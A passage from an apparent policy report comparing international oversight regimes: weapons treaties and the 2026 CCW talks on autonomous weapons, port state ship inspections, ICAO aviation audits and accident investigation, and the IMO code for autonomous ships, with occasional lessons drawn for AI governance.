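The result of a weapons review can depend on where an army uses the weapon. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. In a desert with 40 tanks and 100 trucks, it would pick out 38 tanks and one truck. Near a town with 20 tanks and 2,000 trucks, it would pick out 19 tanks and 20 trucks. Careful reviewers would approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use near the town. They would also have to repeat their work whenever the maker updated the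 software.

Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons without outside involvement and need not publish the result. Only a minority of parties have disclosed that they have a standing review procedure. The equivalent in shipping would be a system in which flag states certified their own ships and ports could not inspect them.

More than 170 states have joined Protocol I, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States signed it, but in 1987 President Reagan refused to send it to the Senate. He objected that it treats some struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation as wars between states, and that it protects some fighters who do not distinguish themselves from civilians. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined either. Britain joined only in 1998 and France in 2001, and both declared that the protocol does not cover nuclear weapons.

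Many of the protocol's rules also bind states that have not joined it, as customary law. The United States, the main military power outside the treaty, has reviewed the legality of new weapons since 1974, three years before Article 36 introduced the duty to do so. This makes weapon reviews easy to agree on, but it also suggests that the duty changed little for the armies best able to carry it out.

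### The convention on conventional weapons and its consensus rule

Protocol I regulates how armies fight but bans no particular weapon, though some delegations had wanted bans on weapons such as napalm. A separate United Nations conference on these weapons adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in October 1980. The main treaty is mostly procedural, and its protocols contain the rules on weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols to join.

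| Protocol | Adopted | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, tightened in 1996 | Restricts mines and booby traps |
| III | 1980 | Restricts incendiary weapons, especially near civilians |
| IV | 1995 | Bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons |
| V | 2003 | Requires parties to clear unexploded munitions, or help clear them, after the fighting |

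The CCW last banned a weapon in 1995, but it has made law since then. Its Protocol V, a binding treaty that entered into force in 2006, deals with what weapons leave behind and doesn't ban any of them. Some press accounts are therefore wrong to say that the CCW has made no law in 30 years, and an opinion article in the Kyiv Post is wrong to date the latest update of the rules on weapons to 1980. States have also made law outside the CCW. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, counted seven new treaties on the law of war in three decades.

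The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. Military powers have done this most, but others have too. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states refused. Many of them had already joined a stricter treaty, made outside the CCW in 2008, and thought a weaker one would legitimize the cluster munitions it still allowed.

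### Why states agreed to ban blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from a distance. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, and the ICRC brought together eye doctors, engineers and lawyers to study the injuries. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Defense Department announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind permanently. A CCW conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV that October.

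Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites the ban on blinding lasers in a study of precedents as proof that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it. It adds that the ban did not hold back other uses of lasers, such as eye surgery. No army has adopted a blinding laser as a regular weapon since the ban.

States gave up little by accepting the protocol, however. Blinding lasers need a clear line of sight, work badly in smoke, and do nothing to vehicles, and armies could use rifles to stop the same soldiers. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. Armies could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs, damage sensors or temporarily dazzle people, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. The protocol also doesn't forbid states from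 developing or storing the banned weapons.

Governments did give something up when they banned blinding lasers. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that was close to production, and a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale. But these weapons were portable and likely to spread, and the countries with the most pilots had the most people at risk of being blinded. The strongest armies gained protection for their own people, so the ban resembles the Geneva Convention of 1864 more than the balloon ban of 1899.

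The best evidence that the weapon's low value mattered is that delegates at the same conference in Vienna failed to tighten the rules on landmines. The consensus rule and the campaigners outside were the same, but many armies had millions of mines in store and relied on them to guard borders.

### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

Delegates resumed the talks in Geneva and agreed in May 1996 to keep anti-personnel mines legal with some restrictions. Mines had to be detectable, for example, but states could put off applying this rule for nine years. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to Ottawa the following year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that let two thirds of the states adopt it. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, and the other governments refused.

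In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty. It forbids them to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, gives them four years to destroy their stocks, and allows no reservations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

The treaty had real effects even without them. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, exports have nearly stopped, and the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991. The treaty required more of its members than the ban on blinding lasers did, since many of them destroyed weapons their armies had planned to use.

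Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the treaty under much greater strain. Russian forces laid mines across large areas, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension or let a party complete a withdrawal while it is at war.

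All five countries that left the treaty border Russia, the neighbour they feared most. The ban did not bind Russia, and they kept to it only while they thought an invasion unlikely. The treaty has not collapsed, since more than 150 other states remain in it. But the withdrawals suggest that a ban without the main military powers lasts best where members do not expect to fight one of them.

### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

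In February 2017 Microsoft tried to start an agreement on cyberattacks, much as campaigners had started the landmine ban. Its president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, under which governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, technology firms or other civilian targets. They would also report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them, and an independent body would investigate who was behind an attack. Despite the name, Smith wanted these rules mainly for peacetime, when the Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly do not apply.

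No government called a conference to negotiate the treaty, but two agreements short of a treaty followed in 2018. In April, Microsoft and 33 other firms signed an accord promising to protect their customers and not to help governments attack innocent people. In November, the French government launched the Paris Call, a declaration on security in cyberspace that states, companies and campaign groups could join.

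Private citizens also began the work that led to the 1864 convention, but the Swiss government then invited other states to negotiate. That convention required armies to give up little, whereas many governments in 2017 used hidden software flaws for spying. A firm can suggest rules and promise to follow some itself, but it cannot give up weapons on a government's behalf.

### Autonomous weapons: from the first mandate to a shared text

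In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and experts first met in May 2014. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once someone activates them, select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses each target.

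The definition is much broader than the one for blinding lasers. It can cover both guns that have defended warships against missiles since the 1980s and drones that hunt people by body heat. Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on its software. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval one day can attack by itself the next, after an update. Mitchell's work on tankers suggests that compliance with such a rule would be hard to check.

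Early support for a ban on autonomous weapons was limited. According to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018), only 26 of 88 participants in that year's talks favoured a complete ban. The Russian foreign ministry said that existing law was enough. Russia was willing to support a Franco-German plan for a political statement on the role of human beings, but that failed too. In November 2019, as Telegraf's *Германия выступает против создания роботов-убийц* reports, 125 states accepted guiding principles. Under these principles, international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for their use, but no weapon is forbidden.

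At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the main states that prevented negotiations. The American delegation's proposal to spend two years working on a voluntary code of conduct won little support. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The conference agreed only to hold ten more days of talks in 2022.

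Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority vote, as the Arms Control Association explains. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations record lists Russia and India among the opponents and China and Israel among the abstainers. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports 161 votes for a later resolution in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 for another in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

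These totals are impressive, but the resolutions are not binding, and a government gives up little by voting for talks. The military powers also became less willing to support even nonbinding resolutions. In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a separate resolution on military AI that only arranged further discussions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records.

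On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries in the CCW's expert talks agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, as saying that the text also covers how the law of war applies to these weapons and affirms the need for human control. The coalition complained that the United States, Russia and others had tried to weaken the text bit by bit. The experts left open whether the text should become a treaty, which made it much easier for opponents to accept.

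### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's next review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiating binding rules, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Campaigners wanted a new protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

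The ICRC also wanted binding rules. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. These rules would still allow a warship's autonomous defences against missiles. The proposal follows a distinction in the landmine treaty, which bans mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates after looking at the target.

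The United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia also opposed binding rules, and on the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates met informally all week and could not carry out their main task of reviewing the existing protocols.

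Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, countries agreed on a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Rauf says Russia also insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

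Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties moved from agreeing to consider "possible measures" in 2021 to agreeing to write an instrument, but the opponents gave up nothing and can still veto its contents or legal form.

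More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a similar figure, nearly 100. Even if all 128 parties had voted, 86 votes would have been enough for the two-thirds majority used in the landmine negotiations. So the consensus rule prevented talks that most parties wanted. It's less clear that it prevented a treaty that would have restrained the leading military powers, since the United States and Russia could have stayed out of a treaty adopted by majority vote, as they did with landmines.

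They have more reason to stay out than they had with lasers. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but software can finish the attack without the link. Few other weapons could do the same job as cheaply.

People outside the armed forces can't easily tell how far the use of autonomous weapons has gone. Experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet that armies use fully autonomous lethal weapons, while activists in WFTV's report say that drones have already struck targets independently in a few cases. The two groups may disagree partly because they define autonomous weapons differently, and public information often doesn't show what a human operator decided.

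A narrower rule against using autonomous weapons to target people might have a better chance. Governments that want autonomous drones to destroy tanks and radars could still agree to it, particularly if they feared that terrorists would get weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposal comes closest to this, but soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so armies would give up far more under even this rule than they did under the ban on blinding lasers.

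If the CCW's talks fail in 2028, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Rauf says the most committed governments are increasingly prepared to do so. Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. The Assembly did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

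## 1982 onward: inspecting ships, auditing aviation authorities and investigating accidents

Shipping and aviation once relied on each government's own checks, as weapons reviews still do. A ship's flag state certified the ship, an airline's home government certified the airline, and other countries mostly accepted the certificates without checking for themselves. Since 1982 states have added outside checks in both industries.

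### Flags of convenience

Liberia, Panama and other countries registered ships for foreign owners who had no other connection to the country. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. Some owners want lenient safety checks as well as lower taxes and wages.

A register earns a fee from every ship, so a strict one risks losing customers. Many registers also leave surveys to private classification societies, which the shipowner pays and can replace. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it doesn't define the link or let other states disregard a ship's flag when the link is missing.

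In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of oil. Eight North Sea countries had agreed that month to check working conditions on foreign ships. After the spill, Europeans demanded checks on safety and pollution too. In 1982 fourteen countries agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on Port State Control (Paris MoU, 2026).

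### How the Paris memorandum works

The memorandum is a voluntary arrangement between maritime authorities and sets no safety standards of its own. Inspectors apply SOLAS, MARPOL and similar treaties to every foreign ship, including those whose flag states never joined, so an owner gains nothing by choosing a flag outside the treaties. It now has 27 active members, including Canada, and its members suspended Russia in May 2022.

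Inspectors use a shared database to determine which ships are due for inspection. It recalculates each ship's risk daily from its type, flag, classification society, company and past record, according to a presentation by the insurer UK P&I Club. A ship with five or more points counts as high risk, according to BIMCO (2018), a shipping association. High-risk ships are due every 6 months, standard ones every 12 and low-risk ones every 36. Inspectors can board sooner after an accident or a serious complaint.

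A twenty-year-old bulk carrier registered in Vanuatu, for example, gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, which makes it high risk. If the owner moved it to Panama's register, it would no longer get the two points for its flag, and it would be due for inspection half as often. To count as low risk, a ship also needs a clean record, including three years without a detention, according to Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

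The inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector tests equipment and may ask the crew to hold a fire or lifeboat drill. In 2025 about 60% of inspections found at least one deficiency, and fire safety was the most common problem. Inspectors usually give the owner a deadline to correct a deficiency, but they detain a ship that is unsafe to sail until the owner has repaired it. They may let it sail to an agreed repair yard for the work.

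As a last resort, authorities can ban a ship from every port in the region, for at least three months the first time. The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), lists 45 bans from 2023 to 2025. Authorities imposed 33 for repeated detentions, 11 because a ship never arrived at the repair yard and one because a ship left port while detained.

The Paris MoU also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, using three years of results for every flag with at least 30 inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the most it will allow, then adds a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are:

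0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections. A 7% detention rate would be 401 detentions, and the margin is 32 either way. Panama would therefore be on the white list with fewer than 369 detentions and on the black list with more than 433. It had 338, which put it on the white list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023 to 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
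| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the best-known open registers, are all on the white list. Their customers include large companies that need quick access to European ports, so these registers would lose business if they ranked badly. The worst records now belong to small registers. But the 7% yardstick is lenient. The average detention rate in 2025 was 4.18%, and a flag can have a higher rate than that and still be on the white list.

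### What the inspections achieve

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001 to test how a ship's age, type and flag affected its number of deficiencies. They also examined 874 repeat inspections and found 63% fewer reported deficiencies than at the previous inspection.

The true effect is probably smaller. Inspectors sometimes catch a ship at its worst, and such a ship would tend to have fewer deficiencies at the next visit even if the first inspection had no effect. Researchers can't correct for this by comparing inspected ships with uninspected ones, because nobody has counted the deficiencies on uninspected ships. Owners may also repair what inspectors look at and neglect the rest. Still, an inspector can hold a ship until its owner repairs it, so it would be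 surprising if inspections had no effect.

Evidence about accidents is weaker. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) credits inspections with a major role in the fall in shipping accidents, but its analysis of 42,000 inspection records from the Indian Ocean covers deficiencies rather than accidents. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, points to a strong correlation between detention rates and casualty rates, but newer ships and better navigation equipment could have lowered both rates.

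The Paris MoU began selecting ships by risk in 2011. Between 2008 and 2017, according to the magazine SWZ Maritime, inspections fell from roughly 24,000 to 18,000 a year and deficiencies from 80,000 to 41,000. Deficiencies per inspection fell from 3.3 to 2.3, while inspectors were concentrating more on risky ships. Most of the gain has since disappeared. In 2025 inspectors found 51,797 deficiencies in 16,474 inspections, or 3.1 each. They detained ships 688 times, and the detention rate has risen from about 3% in 2019 to 4.18%. The Paris MoU found no particular type of deficiency behind the rise.

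A higher detention rate can mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting, much as more recorded torture can mean more torture or better monitoring. Rates are even harder to compare between regions. The American rate in 2025 was 0.85%, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026), while authorities around the Black Sea detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. But the two regions receive different ships and select them for inspection differently.

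### Tankers that never call at port

Since 2022 hundreds of mostly old tankers have carried Russian oil in ways that avoid Western sanctions. Many sail through European waters without stopping at a European port, so port inspectors there never check them. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, and a coastal state can't normally stop a ship just because it looks unsafe.

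Some of these ships also fly false flags, claiming a country that has not registered them. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee discussed a growing number of fraudulent registrations and certificates and began work on guidance for inspectors, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). Flying a false flag can expose a ship to boarding, because a warship may board a ship that has no nationality. In April 2025 the Estonian navy stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which had no valid flag, and inspectors found 40 deficiencies.

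The official statistics don't capture most of this problem. Oil tankers that did call at Paris MoU ports in 2025 had a detention rate of only 2.7%, well below the average for all ships. The equipment rules that Mitchell studied worked because nearly every tanker owner needed to use ports that checked for the equipment. Sanctions created a trade that didn't need those ports. An AI agreement that relied on access to members' markets would have the same weakness if developers could earn enough elsewhere.

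### How auditors check aviation authorities

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then examined how well foreign governments supervised airlines that flew to the United States, and in August 1992 it announced a permanent assessment programme. The FAA rates governments, not airlines. If a government fails the assessment, the country's airlines can keep their existing US routes under closer watch but can't add new ones.

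Mexico failed the FAA's safety assessment in May 2021. For more than two years, its airlines could not add flights to the United States, their most important foreign market, while American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its aviation authority, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

Many governments preferred an international audit to American judgement. ICAO started voluntary audits in 1996 and made them mandatory from January 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, such as licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They ask whether a state has the necessary laws, trained staff and inspections, and whether it deals with the problems it finds. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions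 on which it satisfies the auditors, so a state that satisfies them on 552 of 800 questions scores 69%.

That was also the world average in 2025, according to ICAO. The score measures how well governments supervise aviation, so it doesn't mean that 31% of flights are unsafe. States are better at writing rules than at enforcing them. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, they scored 63% for continuing surveillance and 57% for resolving known safety problems. Accident investigation, at 56%, was the weakest of the eight areas.

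A score can also be out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related activities in 2025, with seven more postponed. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. The official in charge of the programme says ICAO needs to explore setting an age limit for results. Follow-up visits can change a score substantially. Omobola reports that Nigeria's rose from 70% to 91% after one in 2026.

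### Why governments take the audits seriously

ICAO publishes its audit scores and warns other states of significant safety concerns, but it cannot fine a government or ground its airlines. Other states decide how to respond. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new aviation authority and required its international airlines to recertify, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.

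The European Union publishes its own list of banned airlines. It decided to do so after a charter jet flown by the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea in January 2004, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but French travellers had no easy way to know. The first joint list appeared in March 2006. In June 2025 it covered 169 airlines, most of them listed because the EU judged that their home governments supervised them poorly.

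The cases of Thailand and Mexico suggest that an audit works best when failing it costs a country's airlines money, because the airlines then lobby their government for reform. The threat has little effect on countries whose airlines fly only domestic routes, and the countries with the largest markets have little to fear from anyone else's list. Some plans for an AI agency copy the system of auditing governments, and they would need a similar penalty.

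### Accident investigation under Annex 13

ICAO adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention in 1951. Under it, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and the evidence.

The annex says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Police and courts can still hold people responsible, but only in separate proceedings. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses unless the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. A mechanic who expects prosecution has good reason to keep quiet about a missed check. Even with these protections, prosecutors in some countries seize evidence first.

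Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. They can recommend changes to any government or manufacturer, and the recipient should say within 90 days what it will do. Although the recommendations aren't binding, they can lead to binding rules.

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how an investigation into one airline's accident can change the rules for all airlines. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the pilots stalled it. Searchers needed almost two years to find the flight recorders, whose locator beacons had worked for only about 30 days. In December 2009 the French investigators recommended beacons that last 90 days, and an ICAO standard required them from 2018, eight years later.

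Many investigations never get that far. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, is concerned that delays in investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Protected testimony could make AI developers' incident reports more candid. But governments would first have to agree on what counts as an accident and who leads the inquiry when a system built in one country causes harm in many.

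### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968 to 1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978 to 1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998 to 2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008 to 2017 | 7.9 million |
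| 2018 to 2022 | 13.7 million |

The latest annual figures are close to the last ones in that series. ICAO counts 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, or one in about 13 million. Figures vary a lot from year to year. The rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The total accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025). The count also depends on the definition. ICAO, which includes only scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes, lists four fatal accidents in 2025, while IATA (2026) lists eight.

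International rules deserve some of the credit for the long decline in risk, but nobody can say how much. Risk was already falling by about half every decade before ICAO began its audits. Jet engines, simulators, radar and devices that warn pilots of high ground all contributed, and the United States often required new equipment before ICAO did. Risk fell fastest, by about two thirds, between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, as audits spread and the EU list took effect. That timing fits the view that audits helped, but better ground-warning systems also became standard in those years.

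Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record and found that in 2018 to 2022 the death risk was about 36 times as high in the worst group as in the best. Nearly all of these countries belonged to ICAO and had accepted the same standards, so the standards alone can't explain the best group's low risk. Wealth, modern fleets and capable inspectors probably matter more. ICAO has contributed mainly by spreading improvements that a few countries and manufacturers developed first, and this has worked best where governments had the money and staff to apply them.

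### The Boeing 737 MAX and borrowed trust

The United States certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new control system could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Mutual recognition and agreements between regulators let other countries put the aircraft into service without repeating the American certification work.

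A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, while the FAA still said it saw no reason to do so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. European regulators reviewed the design themselves and allowed flights again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

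Mutual recognition can therefore spread one regulator's mistake to dozens of countries. An audit is unlikely to catch such a mistake, because auditors check whether an authority has procedures and staff but do not test each aircraft design. Indonesia's accident investigation under Annex 13 was more effective, and its final report of October 2019 described the faults in the design and its certification as well as errors by the airline and crew. But the preliminary findings had not been enough to ground the fleet before the second crash. Governments that relied on one country's tests of a frontier AI model would face the same risk, and they would need enough experts of their own to know when to stop trusting those tests.

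### MH17 and the limits of ICAO's authority

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine handed the Annex 13 investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in October 2015 that a Russian-made Buk missile had hit the aircraft and that Ukraine should have closed the airspace. The Board did not say who fired the missile, which was a question for a separate criminal investigation. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence.

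Australia and the Netherlands also brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but it did not enter into force until 1998. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention, the first time it had decided a dispute between states on its merits.

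Russia rejected the decision and appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. Under Article 86, an appeal in a case of this kind suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. If Russia loses and still doesn't comply, the convention's penalty is the loss of its vote in the Assembly and Council. ICAO can't compel a government to pay compensation or hand over suspects. The audits had force because states could restrict foreign airlines that wanted to fly there, but by 2025 most Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines and had little left to restrict.

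States also punish ordinary violations unevenly. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention requires them to make sure aircraft follow the rules of the air and to prosecute anyone who breaks them. In October 2026 ICAO reported that enforcement is "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*. Its Legal Committee proposed a contact system for states to notify one another of suspected violations, and the first guidance on Article 12 in the convention's 82 years. The committee also wants to let states meet their duty to prosecute through fines, civil actions or training as well as criminal trials. That would make compliance easier, but also make it harder to tell which governments are enforcing the rules.

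## 2017 to 2026: the shipping agency's rules for autonomous ships and its deadlock over carbon

Port inspectors check ships against treaties written for ships with a captain and crew on board. When engineers began testing ships that people steer from shore or that steer themselves, the IMO had to work out how those treaties applied. During the same years, its members negotiated a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In 2026 they adopted a code for autonomous ships and postponed the charge for a second time.

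### Reading old treaties for ships without crews

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee began its work on autonomous ships by reviewing its existing treaties. According to IMO, this review ran from 2017 to May 2021. Schuler's *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives the starting year as 2021, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives it as 2018. The Coast Guard may be counting from December 2018, when the committee agreed on its method, according to the law journal article *The IMO MASS Regulatory Scoping Exercise*. A second committee finished reviewing the treaties on liability in July 2021, and a third finished reviewing those on port formalities in May 2022, according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*.

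For each provision, the reviewers asked whether it prevented autonomous ships from operating, applied to them without difficulty, needed clarifying or amending, or did not apply at all. They considered four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers run the ship with automated help.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with nobody on board.
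4. The ship's own system makes the decisions.

The hardest problems concerned the roles that treaties give to people. Treaties assign duties to a "master", the captain in command, and it was unclear who that was on a ship with no one aboard. Rules on bridge alarms and firefighting assumed that someone would be aboard to respond. The Legal Committee noted that "fault", "negligence" and "intention" would also need attention when autonomous technology caused the harm. The Maritime Safety Committee preferred to write a single new code rather than amend the treaties one at a time.

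### What the code requires

The committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The section on the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records no vote. The code took effect on 1 July for large cargo ships that trade internationally, and IMO says it will be voluntary for at least two years.

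The code's basic test is whether an autonomous or remotely controlled ship is as safe, secure and clean as a conventional one. Much of the code is goal-based, which means it sets a result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. For example, a traditional rule might require a sailor to keep watch from the bridge, while a goal-based rule would require the ship to detect other vessels in time to avoid them. The owner could then try to prove that cameras and radar do this as well as a sailor.

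Designers have to assess what could go wrong, including cyberattacks and lost connections. The code also covers remote operations centres, where people on shore supervise or steer a ship. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from shore, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that the people in charge, on board or remote, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override them.

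Governments agreed on all this partly by leaving difficult questions to each flag state. A flag state can choose whether to apply the international training standards for seafarers to remote operators. It may also treat a remote operations centre as part of the ship's bridge, although one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to know whether this was sensible. Some registers could use this freedom to attract shipowners with lenient rules.

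Job losses may cause trouble later. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition for the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who would need other work.

### From voluntary to binding rules

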